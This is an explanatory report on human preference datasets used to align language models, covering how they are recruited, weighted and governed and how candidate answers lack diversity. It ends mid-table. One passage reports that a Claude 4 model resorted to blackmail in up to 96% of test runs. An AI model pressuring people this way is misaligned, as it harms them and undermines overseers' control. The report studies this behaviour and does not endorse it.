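# Shared human preference datasets for AI alignment: whom they represent and how they are governed

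## What a preference dataset is and why researchers share them

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, AI answers and people's judgements of which answers are better. Companies and academic researchers use these datasets to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to test whether the models' answers suit their readers. The datasets are most useful for tasks with no single correct answer that a computer could check, such as writing a kind reply to a grieving person. People can recognise a kind reply far more easily than they can define one. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expected human feedback to have its biggest advantage over other methods in such cases.

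A preference dataset consists of records. The record below is imaginary, but its prompt and answers come from an illustration in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025).

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "I'm struggling with a loss" |
| Candidate answer A | "May the love and support of your faith bring you strength..." |
| Candidate answer B | "Remember that healing takes time..." |
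| Choice | A |
| Participant code | P0417 |

The participant is the person who gives the judgement, and the candidate answers are the model outputs they choose from. The format varies between datasets. Bai and colleagues showed two answers at a time, while Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) showed up to four and had participants score each one on a slider.

Some earlier datasets left out the participant code, and Kirk and colleagues list this among the gaps they wanted to fill. Without the code, researchers can see that somebody preferred the religious answer, but they can't look up what else that person chose or check a linked survey, if there is one, to see whether that person is religious.

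### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model that has only learned to predict text will just keep writing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook last updated in November 2026, gives the example of a large untuned model asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model gave the right name, then went on to write about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and plant breeders' rights. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the technique that first turned such models into popular assistants.

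*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that participants had written to about 13,000 prompts. After this training, the model responded broadly like an assistant.

For each of some 33,000 prompts, participants then ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking four answers produces six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine produces 36, so a modest amount of work yields many comparisons. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that participants would probably prefer.

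The last stage doesn't involve participants. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because too much optimisation against the score can produce answers that score well but aren't good. The team could then collect new comparisons on the improved model and repeat the process. Participants preferred the biggest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters.

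The link between choices and scores is a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(−(r_A−r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives the religious answer in the record above a score of 2 and the secular one a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a participant picks the religious answer is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference. Training compares such predictions with what participants chose. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the participant chose the religious answer and 1.31 if they chose the secular one. In the second case, the training step reduces the difference between the scores.

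The score depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on who is judging. If 100 people judge the two replies to the grieving user, and 70 firmly want the religious one while 30 just as firmly want the secular one, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 0.85. The gap would be the same if all 100 were nearly indifferent and each picked the religious reply seven times out of ten. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists as a presumption of the method that one model can represent many people's preferences by aggregating them.

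Bai and colleagues faced the same limit. They checked their reward models against the formula and found the predicted percentages accurate for helpfulness data. They concluded that people would prefer the tuned model at a predictable rate if those people resembled the participants, but the formula can't be used to check whether they do.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a newer method, doesn't need a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, replacing the reinforcement-learning step with a supervised objective (*Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities*, 2026). Standard DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but an answer's score now measures how much more likely the model in training is to produce it than the starting model was. DPO is simpler to run, but its formula is missing the same term.

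### Three early datasets

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after a screening test. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Two contractors would agree on a comparison about 73% of the time, but only one person judged most comparisons, to save money, so the data shows little of this disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people". They also acknowledged their own influence, since they wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room.

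The team had some evidence that the result was not limited to those 40 people. A separate group of contractors, who had produced no training data, liked InstructGPT about as much. When the team trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of its participants, the models predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the people whose choices they were trained on. This is only slightly reassuring, because the separate group came from the same two suppliers.

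Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released the data usually known as "helpful and harmless" in the same year. In the helpfulness part, participants asked a model for assistance and picked the better of two answers at each turn. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the worse answer. Bai and colleagues let the participants decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The participants were mostly US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and at one stage roughly 20 of them had supplied about 80% of the data. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the participants' choices only about 63% of the time.

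Zhang and colleagues later counted 115 participants and 169,352 comparisons in this dataset, an average of nearly 1,500 per participant. The busiest participants presumably made far more. Zhang and colleagues also class the release as not disaggregated, meaning that users cannot separate one participant's judgements from another's.

OpenAssistant instead relied on unpaid volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people contributed to 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Volunteers wrote the prompts and most of the assistant's answers, then ranked the answers. The project had more than a hundred times as many contributors as Anthropic's, but they were not a cross-section of humanity. English and Spanish dominate because the project grew out of the English-speaking open-source community and well-known figures in Spanish machine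 learning publicised it. A few very active users supplied a significant share of the material. Most of the 270 contributors who answered a survey were men. It seems that size and openness alone do not produce a representative sample, meaning one whose make-up matches a named population on named traits.

### Why researchers share the data

The most obvious reason to share preference data is that it is expensive to collect. Someone has to pay, train and supervise participants, or build a website that volunteers enjoy using. Kilcher and colleagues complained that feedback data is expensive and often proprietary, which confined this research to a few laboratories, and they released theirs so that others could take part. Sharing also helps with replication. If a laboratory reports that its training method makes a model safer but keeps the comparisons to itself, nobody outside can tell whether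 the improvement came from the method or the data.

Bai and colleagues described alignment data (data for teaching a model how to behave) as a public good. They had let crowdworkers judge good behaviour by common sense, which was enough for testing a technique, but they did not think researchers alone should decide how deployed models ought to behave. They suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a high-quality preference dataset, under a governance structure that gave more of society a part in the decisions. At present, they noted, private companies make those decisions opaquely and with a financial interest in the outcome. They also warned that a company that builds its dataset from users' conversations can cite users' privacy as grounds for never sharing it. They proposed keeping alignment data separate from commercial data from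 the start, so that companies would not come to treat safety as something to guard from competitors.

Most of this argument, which notably came from a company, holds up well, but one step looks weak. Bai and colleagues accepted that language models can do harm but saw no similar case against releasing alignment data. A page later, they warn that anyone who can optimise a model to be harmless can also do the reverse. More than a quarter of the comparisons they collected record which answer was more harmful. The risk may well be small compared with the benefits, but it is not zero. The argument also hardly addresses the risk to participants' privacy.

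A dataset that is expensive to make but costs almost nothing to copy tends to be used in many studies. Zhang and colleagues used PRISM's prompts to test whether existing methods could learn diverse preferences, because PRISM was the most diverse open dataset then available. When they published their own dataset, Community Alignment, they compared it in detail with only two others, PRISM and Anthropic's. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, observe that many alignment datasets share the Bradley–Terry format and that many of the judgements come from very small pools of people. The tastes of a hundred or so crowdworkers can therefore influence a long series of papers. Ten studies that use the same participants are also weaker evidence than they appear, since any peculiarity of those participants will affect all ten.

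### How far laboratories still rely on people

Laboratories still use human comparisons, though they depend on them less than before. Lambert now describes RLHF as one part of a larger process. It comes between instruction tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and training on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can verify the result. RLHF is used for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes an alternative even in these areas, which is to train on rubrics, or lists of written criteria for an answer, with an AI judge doing the scoring.

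The mix can change quickly, as it recently has at Anthropic. According to the company's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), the vast majority of its alignment training at the time of its Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chat-based RLHF data. That data contained no examples of a model acting on its own with software tools, and in tests of such situations one Claude 4 model resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic has since added documents about Claude's constitution (a long statement of the values it wants the model to have), answers that spell out ethical reasoning, and a wider range of training situations. When it published a new constitution in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the text to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. These rankings have the same form as the record at the start of this section, but Claude makes the choice instead of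 a person.

Human feedback is still part of training. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which has two Anthropic researchers among its four authors, states that training has moved well beyond human feedback alone but that such feedback "continues to play a central role". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) also finds that most providers depend heavily on RLHF, and adds that they disclose little about how they do it.

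Comparisons are also used in less obvious ways. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a dataset of pairwise preferences to train a system to write and apply rubrics. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) notes that an AI judge's preferences may differ from people's and uses a set of human judgements to correct them, which worked better than simply pooling the human and AI judgements. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) acknowledges that AI feedback is much cheaper and easier to scale, but suggests that some human feedback may remain necessary, at least for checking whether a model matches human values.

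People, then, probably make a shrinking share of the comparisons, and the ones they make are increasingly used to calibrate and check AI judges. The size of that share is hard to estimate because Anthropic's two accounts give no figure and "RLHF data" may include AI-generated feedback, which the company has used since 2023. If people's role has changed in this way, the choice of participants may matter more per judgement than it did in 2022, because each human comparison now influences more automated ones. AI feedback still leaves the problem of whose preferences count. Ziems and colleagues point out that it moves the decisions from participants to the AI judge and whoever writes its instructions.

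Three questions therefore remain open for any preference dataset. The first is whom the data represent, given who took part and what they saw. The second is what anyone may infer from the choices. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average approval to conversations with a marked potential to distort their beliefs or values, so even an accurate record of what people liked may not show what is good for them. The third is who controls the data, including what happens to them after the participants have finished.

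## Choosing and recruiting the people who give feedback

Anyone who builds a preference dataset has to decide whose preferences to collect. A company might want its users' preferences, and a government might want its residents'. In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) considers three possible publics but leaves the question open: users, people who take part in studies or polls, and anyone who wants to report a problem. The essay came out of a workshop on public feedback about AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

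The choice of whom to ask can reverse the result. At the workshop, the computer scientist Emma Pierson showed polls in which AI experts and users of Claude were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A developer who asked only users would get a positive answer that was correct for users but did not represent the country's opinion.

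Users are the easiest group to reach, because they leave records. Dai has studied posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and thinks they gave access to a real population of users and the topics those users cared about, but calls this "a very particular choice" of public. Such records show how people behave when no researcher is asking them anything, but rarely why they used the product or what came of it. Researchers can ask about both in a structured study, though this puts people in an artificial situation.

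Many people are affected by a language model without ever using one. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a model that helps doctors take clinical notes. The patient, the patient's family and the insurer never use it, but mistakes in the notes matter to all of them. Ziems and colleagues suggest looking for people with little voice in the design and people the system is most likely to harm, though they offer no formula for deciding whom to include. This is sensible advice for choosing whom to consult, but it doesn't provide a way to draw a sample, since nobody has a list of everyone affected.

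The remaining option is to let people volunteer feedback. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system through which anyone who interacts with a particular AI product can report an experience that seemed problematic. The system's operators would combine the reports over time. This could reveal problems that no researcher had thought to ask about, but it would leave out people who never report anything.

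### What a sample allows one to infer

The method of recruitment limits what anyone can conclude about the chosen population. In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a list that covers the population, so that everyone has a known chance of selection. They can then estimate how common a view is and attach a margin of error. If a share p of n randomly drawn people hold the view, the 95% margin is about

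1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

If 1,500 randomly sampled people split evenly on a question, the margin of error is ±2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. In practice, some people refuse to take part, which makes that margin less reliable. Probability samples are also slow and expensive, and none of the datasets in this section uses one.

A quota sample from an online panel is much cheaper. Panel members have signed up to answer surveys or do small paid tasks, and the researcher admits them until the sample matches the population on chosen traits, such as age and gender. The sample is representative only on those traits. To draw conclusions about the population, researchers have to assume that people who join panels think like people of the same age and gender who don't. Election pollsters can check this assumption against the results, but researchers have no such check when they ask how a chatbot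 should talk to a grieving person.

The quotas in a balanced sample need not match any population. A researcher might recruit 100 people from each region of the world so that each group is large enough to study and compare with the others. The overall average is much harder to interpret. If Oceania and Asia each supply 100 people, an Australian's opinion has about a hundred times the influence it would have in a sample proportional to population.

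Volunteers can show that a view or a problem exists, but not how common it is. When the US government invited comments on open and closed AI systems, about 300 Americans replied. According to *Talking to a Brick Wall* (2025), they were not representative of the Americans who use or might be affected by these systems, and they probably had a direct stake in the outcome. Their arguments may have been excellent, but officials could learn very little about public opinion by counting them.

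### PRISM: two quota samples and a balanced remainder

Kirk and colleagues recruited PRISM's 1,500 participants in late 2023 through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. They used quota samples for the United Kingdom and the United States and a balanced sample for the rest of the world.

Prolific offers ready-made samples for the UK and the US that follow simplified census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. The smallest such sample is 300 people, so the team opened 300 places in each country. Two cyberattacks interrupted the work, and when some participants came back, Prolific had given their places to others. The team kept and paid everyone, and ended up with 386 people in the US and 341 in the UK. If a group's places take too long to fill, as can happen with people over 65, Prolific gives them to other groups. It also matches each trait separately,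 so a sample can have the right number of women and of Black participants but the wrong number of Black women.

Kirk and colleagues then compared the samples with recent census data. The UK sample was fairly close, but the US one had too many White and middle-aged people. They selected better-matched subsets of 243 people in the UK and 230 in the US, but some groups were still off by about 7 percentage points. The samples were too small to do much better. A proportional sample would have needed 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24, and there were no Asian women aged 45 to 54. Kirk and colleagues point out that discarding people to improve the match on age, gender and ethnicity also makes the sample worse at capturing other characteristics, such as politics or income.

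Elsewhere the main difficulty was finding enough people. Participants had to be fluent in English and live in the country where they were born, a rule meant to exclude expatriates. About 12% did not meet this rule, but the team kept them. Of the roughly 100,000 Prolific workers who passed both filters, 70% lived in the UK or the US. The team therefore ran 33 recruitment studies, including the British and American ones, and set quotas to recruit similar numbers from each region of the world. They balanced 25 of these studies by gender. Because of the quotas, an eligible person's chance of taking part varied widely by country. The team recruited 77 of the 389 eligible New Zealanders, or one in five, but only 7 of the 3,284 eligible Portuguese.

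However, quotas can't recruit people who are not on the platform. Every eligible worker in Africa lived in South Africa. A single study for Asia recruited 18 of 32 eligible people. The 75 countries cited in PRISM's abstract are participants' countries of birth, and 23 of them supplied one person each. Participants lived in only 38 countries. Outside the Middle East, the only Asian countries of residence were Japan and South Korea, so nobody reported living in India or China. Of the 50 people in the Middle East group, 47 were born in Israel.

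PRISM's participants are 64.6% White, and 59% have a university degree. About half are under 35, and about half are not religious. They include 487 Christians, 42 Jews and 31 Muslims. About 99% of the text is in English.

PRISM's participants are still far more varied than those of earlier datasets. About 41% have no degree, compared with roughly a tenth of the InstructGPT contractors who answered a demographic survey. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge the dataset's limits, writing of "the 'tyranny of the (English-speaking) crowdworker'". They note that the British and American samples cause part of the skew, and that researchers can remove or shrink them. Doing so would improve the balance between regions but would not add anyone from India.

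### Community Alignment's two groups of people

Meta's Community Alignment paper describes two separate groups of people. The polling company YouGov recruited the first, 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang and colleagues call these samples nationally representative, matched on age, gender, education and region, and in the US also on race. YouGov usually recruits from panels that people choose to join, so the samples are best understood as high-quality quota samples. The 15,000 respondents judged a fixed set of prompts and answers, and Zhang and colleagues compared their choices with the behaviour of 21 language models.

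The second group, which made the dataset that Meta released for training and research, consists of 3,603 people in the same five countries. Meta hired them through a data-labelling company in the spring and autumn of 2025. It asked the company to match each country's generative AI users, rather than its residents as a whole, on age, gender, education and ethnicity. No ethnicity figures existed for AI users, so Meta used census data or the best substitute. So even if recruitment had gone perfectly, the two groups would have represented different populations.

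The company could usually invite the right mix of people, but some groups took part at higher rates than others. In India, 69% of participants were men. People over 55 struggled with the software, and staff had to help them by video call. Education was the hardest trait to control, partly because all participants, even those who judged answers in Hindi or Portuguese, needed some English to follow the instructions and explain their choices. In the US, 77% of participants had at least completed post-secondary education.

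Meta responded with the autumn round, which focused on groups that were scarce in the spring. Zhang and colleagues also selected a better-matched subset in each country, using an algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues published in 2021 for choosing citizens' assemblies. The subsets contain 2,215 people: 775 in India, 575 in Brazil, 350 in the US, 290 in Italy and 225 in France. Their shares by age, gender and ethnicity are within 5 percentage points of the targets, except for people over 55 in France and Italy, where the gap is up to 10 points.

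Zhang and colleagues call these subsets "balanced" rather than "representative", partly to distinguish them from the YouGov samples, which match on more traits. Kirk and colleagues used "representative" for British and American samples that match on the same three traits as the balanced subsets, so the difference in wording is weak evidence of which data are better. Zhang and colleagues are less careful in their abstract, where they call Community Alignment the "most representative" dataset of its kind to date.

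Their caution looks justified. Among US participants, 33% described themselves as left-leaning and 17% as right-leaning. In the balanced subset, the figures are 34% and 15%, so matching on age, gender and ethnicity slightly widened the gap. Education levels hardly changed. American users of AI may lean left, in which case some of this imbalance would be accurate. But Zhang and colleagues recorded political orientation without matching on it, and a user of the dataset can't assume that balancing three traits also balances a fourth. The choice of target population matters as well. People over 55 make up only 6% of the Indian subset and 8% of the Brazilian one, and both figures count as close to target because the targets describe AI users.

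### Collective Alignment 1 and the three datasets compared

OpenAI collected its dataset to compare public opinion with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 participants who lived in 19 countries and came originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the US. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language, which probably made the task easier for people who read English better than they write it.

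OpenAI describes a wide range of ages, races, education levels and experience with AI, but does not name a population that the group was supposed to match. It acknowledges that the English requirement "and other criteria" introduced selection bias. The group is best treated as a varied collection of people whose answers can reveal objections that OpenAI's staff had missed. Percentages calculated from those answers strictly apply only to the 1,000 people in the group.

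| | PRISM | Community Alignment | Collective Alignment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500, of whom 1,396 talked to models and 104 only filled in the survey | 3,603 | About 1,000 |
| Countries of residence | 38 | 5 | 19 |
| Languages | English (99% of text) | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | English for reading, native language allowed for reasons |
| Traits matched | Age, gender and ethnicity in the UK and US; gender in most other studies | Age, gender and ethnicity, in subsets totalling 2,215 people | None stated |
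| Pay per hour | £9 | $28–90, depending on country and education | Not stated |

Participants in all three datasets needed some English. This excluded a large part of humanity, including most of the people for whom a chatbot's performance in other languages matters most.

### What weighting can and cannot repair

Weighting means counting some participants more and others less so that each group's share of the sample matches its share of the population. Suppose a researcher wants PRISM to match the world only in its share of Muslims. About a quarter of the world's people are Muslim, which would be 375 of 1,500 participants, but PRISM has 31. Each of them must count 375/31, or about 12.1 times. The other 1,469 participants must count as 1,125, or about 0.77 times each. One Muslim participant then has nearly 16 times as much influence as one non-Muslim participant.

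This makes the results less precise, because a quarter of the total weight rests on 31 people. The statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise average. If w is each person's weight, then

n_eff = (Σw)²/Σw²

The weights add up to 1,500, and their squares add up to 31 × 12.1² + 1,469 × 0.766², or about 5,400. The effective sample size is therefore 1,500²/5,400, or about 417. The researcher has paid 1,500 people, but the results are only as precise as an unweighted sample of 417 would give. The margin of error on an evenly split question grows from ±2.5 to ±4.8 percentage points.

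Weighting doesn't help with questions about Muslims in particular. With 31 Muslim participants, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/31), or about ±18 points. If half of them preferred a certain answer, the plausible range for all Muslims would be 32% to 68%. PRISM's 68,371 scored answers do little to narrow that range, because more answers from the same 31 people mostly add information about those 31 people.

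Even this margin is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the 31 were a random sample of the world's Muslims. They were fluent English speakers with Prolific accounts who chose to do a study about AI. None of PRISM's participants reported living in Indonesia, Pakistan, India, Bangladesh or Nigeria, the countries with the largest Muslim populations. If 80% of Muslims worldwide would prefer that a grieving person get a religious reply, but only half of those on Prolific would, weighting would leave the estimate for Muslims at 50% and give that error twelve times as much influence on the overall result.

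Weighting can't make up for a group with no members in the dataset, because there are no responses to weight. Researchers also can't weight by a trait that nobody recorded. They could weight Community Alignment by political orientation, for example, but only because participants reported it. Weighting can correct modest imbalances in recorded traits, but the only real remedy for the larger gaps in these datasets is to recruit more people, in the languages they speak and probably through more than one platform.

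### How pay affects who takes part

There is little evidence about how changing pay would affect the make-up of these samples. Dai writes that a typical academic study on Prolific promises up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states. The same sum can be significant in other countries. The workshop's participants were unsure how to reason about pay's effect on who takes part.

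PRISM's flat rate raises the same problem. £9 an hour was presumably more attractive in South Africa or Mexico than in Norway or Switzerland, so the samples may differ between countries in ways unrelated to culture. For example, a Mexican participant might have done the study as serious paid work and a Norwegian one out of curiosity. This is a guess, and it can't be tested with PRISM because everyone received the same rate.

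Community Alignment paid at least twice as much, and its participants were still unusually well educated. Higher pay does not seem to be enough by itself, but the comparison is weak. Community Alignment had its own English requirement and a demanding training phase of ten tasks, and the labelling company set different rates for different countries and education levels. A proper test would randomly vary the pay offered to members of one panel for the same task and compare who accepted. Neither team did this, so it is plausible but unproven that better pay would make preference data more representative.

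### Answers written by AI

Pay may also affect how people take part. When money is the only reward, some participants will want to finish as fast as possible, and a chatbot can now write their answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) measured how often participants use AI this way. In July and August 2025, they gave 250 people in the US a survey about drones and privacy, and recorded typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. Under 10% of participants on Prolific appeared to have used AI for at least one written answer, compared with over 80% on Mechanical Turk, the marketplace that supplied most of Anthropic's early participants.

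These figures are rough because each version of the survey had only about 50 participants, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI. They also counted people who only had a chatbot polish their grammar, so 80% is not the share of worthless answers. Still, the gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance. Every participant had an approval rating above 98%, which suggests that the usual filter for reliable workers does little to prevent AI use. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the data worse.

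PRISM recruited participants in 2023, when fewer people used chatbots, and did so through Prolific, the better of the two platforms. Kirk and colleagues asked participants not to use AI and said they would not pay those who did. The team then read 100 samples of participants' writing and judged that none came from a model. If all those judgements were correct, the true share of AI-written text would be below about 3%. But research that Xu and Malkin review found that people recognise AI text only slightly better than chance, so the low rate on Prolific two years later is probably more reassuring.

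Software agents that complete whole surveys on their own are a newer threat. Xu and Malkin found none among their participants in 2025. When they tested several agents, the agents often admitted to being AI and declined to answer surveys meant for people. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites an unpublished study from the same year in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video-based attention check, compared with 17% of 240 runs by AI agents. This is good evidence that agents had not overrun Prolific, although the check would not catch a real person who watches the video and then pastes the next question into a chatbot. The situation could also change quickly. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) warns of the effect of agents that anyone can run at little cost.

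Most of this research concerns written answers, but a preference dataset consists largely of clicks. Zhang and colleagues asked for written reasons for some choices and removed participants who pasted their reasons or seemed to have used AI. In total, they removed more than 350 people for failing several quality checks. A participant who asks a chatbot which of four answers is best and then clicks on it leaves much less evidence. Such AI use could be especially harmful in a dataset meant to capture disagreement, because AI-written survey answers tend to be less varied than people's own.

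## The prompts and answers that participants are shown

Even an attentive participant from a well-chosen sample can choose only among the answers on the screen. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a grieving user. Suppose one group of a chatbot's users wants comfort that draws on faith and another wants a secular reply. If the model that writes the candidate answers almost never mentions faith, both groups will usually have to choose between secular answers, such as advice to rest or advice to call a friend. Even if the groups choose differently, their choices won't show that they disagree about whether comfort should draw on faith.

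Neither recruiting more religious participants nor weighting would solve this. A reward model learns from the differences between the answers in a pair, so it needs some pairs in which only one answer is religious. Without them, it will still score a religious reply, but the score will be a guess based on unrelated choices.

Pollsters have studied for decades how the options in a question affect the results. Zhang and colleagues argue that people who build preference datasets have largely overlooked this effect, even though language models usually write the options and may have their own leanings.

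### What 15,000 people preferred

Zhang and colleagues described values along two dimensions to test whether models offer enough variety. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived these dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study.

The first dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People at the traditional end stress religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride, while people at the secular-rational end put more weight on reason, individual choice and social change. The second dimension runs from survival to self-expression values. People at the survival end stress economic and physical security and tend to have little trust in outsiders, while people at the self-expression end stress autonomy, diversity, environmental protection and a say in public decisions.

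A pilot with about 200 people in each of five countries also covered individualism and gender roles. Participants could write the answer they would have liked, which let them raise values the researchers had missed. People's preferences differed most along the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, so 70% of the prompts in the main survey concerned those dimensions.

That survey used the 15,000 YouGov respondents. Each saw 20 prompts, drawn at random from 60 everyday requests such as "Who were the Normans?" and "Help me talk to my mom". Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one of Meta's open models, wrote the four short answers shown with each prompt. For the three answers they describe as hand-curated, Zhang and colleagues asked the model for responses reflecting different values, then picked one for each end of a dimension and one that was balanced. The fourth was the model's default answer, written without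 any instruction about values.

One prompt reads "I'm very tired. Can I skip my exercise today?" The traditional answer is to push through, the secular-rational one is to listen to your body and rest, and the balanced one is to do an easier workout. A participant scored 0 for choosing a traditional answer, 0.5 for a balanced one and 1 for a secular-rational one. The average of these scores was the participant's position on the traditional versus secular-rational dimension. Survival and self-expression answers were scored the same way.

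In all five countries, most people scored near the middle of both dimensions, but many scored well towards each end. The spread looked much the same in India as in France. This is surprising, because Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions explain a lot of the variation between countries in the original World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the everyday prompts. The survey's questions cover topics such as God, abortion and national pride, which rarely matter to everyday requests like writing a headline for a blog post about Miami. A developer therefore can't simply infer a country's chatbot preferences from its answers to a values survey.

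These results leave out every case in which a participant chose the default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Zhang and colleagues had good reason to exclude these cases, because the default usually leaned secular-rational or towards self-expression, and counting it would have given those values two of the four options.

However, excluding the default answers leaves little data about each person. About 14 of the 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions. If Americans chose the default for 61% of those, five or six choices remain, or two or three per dimension. Someone who picked three times at random would have a 30% chance of scoring below 0.2 or above 0.8. Some of the apparent variety is therefore probably noise, but it is unlikely that all of it is, because the pattern partly remains when the default answers are counted,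 which roughly doubles the number of choices for Americans. Scores then shift towards self-expression, but many people in every country stay on the survival side, and the traditional and secular-rational sides stay balanced.

Participants may also have chosen answers for reasons unrelated to values, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. In one prompt, the user asks for keyboard shortcuts. The default answer lists six, while the self-expression answer lists none and includes a question about what kind of workflow the user wants to create. A participant who picked the default may just have wanted shortcuts.

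### How similar the models' answers were

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 language models from several companies, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The models answered freely, 20 times per prompt. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer was more or less secular-rational, or more or less self-expressive, than the balanced answer that people had seen. On the labelled survey answers, it was right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension.

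In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expressive quarter of the chart. Scores in French, Italian and Portuguese were a little more scattered. In Hindi, some models' scores moved towards traditional and survival values. Zhang and colleagues call the models' uniformity an algorithmic monoculture.

Their headline figure is that the models' English answers matched only 41% of human preference scores. To calculate it, they took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. This is not the share of people whom the models satisfy, since most American choices went to the default answer, the kind that models normally give. The figure is also weak evidence of how people's values are distributed. If the lowest model scores were at the midpoint, people choosing at random would produce a match of roughly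 40% too. The narrow range of the models' answers is better supported, and it is the finding that matters for building a dataset.

Most builders of preference datasets obtain candidate answers by asking a model the same question several times, or by asking several models once each. They usually set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, fairly high. Each answer is independent of the others. If a model gives a traditional answer with probability p, the chance that a set of four contains at least one is

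1 − (1 − p)⁴

Averaged across models, only 15% of such sets contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival answer. If the probability of each kind of answer were the same for every prompt and model, about 4% of individual answers would be traditional and about 9% would be survival answers. At that 4% rate, a researcher would have to show participants about 23 answers at a time for 60% of sets to include a traditional one.

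Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because it varies a model's wording, and reworded answers can still express the same values. When Zhang and colleagues sent GPT-4o the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four answers began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

### Negatively correlated sampling

Zhang and colleagues instead propose negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. Although there are more sophisticated ways to do this, the researchers asked one model to write all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Because the model writes the answers together, each one can depend on those before it.

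With this instruction, one of GPT-4o's replies to the procrastinating user offered a chat, another suggested talking through the task, and a third warned that chatting might be one more way to delay. Across the survey prompts, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. The instruction names neither dimension, so the models evidently could express these values but rarely did by default.

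To find out whether the extra variety helps a model learn, Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment with the opening prompts from PRISM. They used 5,463 prompts for training and 608 for testing, and compared three sources of candidate answers:

- Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, sampled independently
- the 21 models that originally answered PRISM's participants, also sampled independently
- Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with negatively correlated sampling

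This experiment used the GPT-4o judge instead of human participants. For each of the four values, the judge simulated a participant who always preferred the answer that most expressed that value, such as the most traditional or the most secular-rational answer. Zhang and colleagues then tried to teach these preferences to two Llama models in four ways. The first was to put ten prompts and their chosen answers in the model's instructions, without any training. The others were supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the chosen answers; fine-tuning followed by DPO; and fine-tuning followed by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

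Finally, the judge compared each adapted model with the original. A win rate of 50% means the adapted model expressed the target value no more than the original did. The table gives the results for the larger Llama model after DPO.

| Target value | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, negatively correlated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
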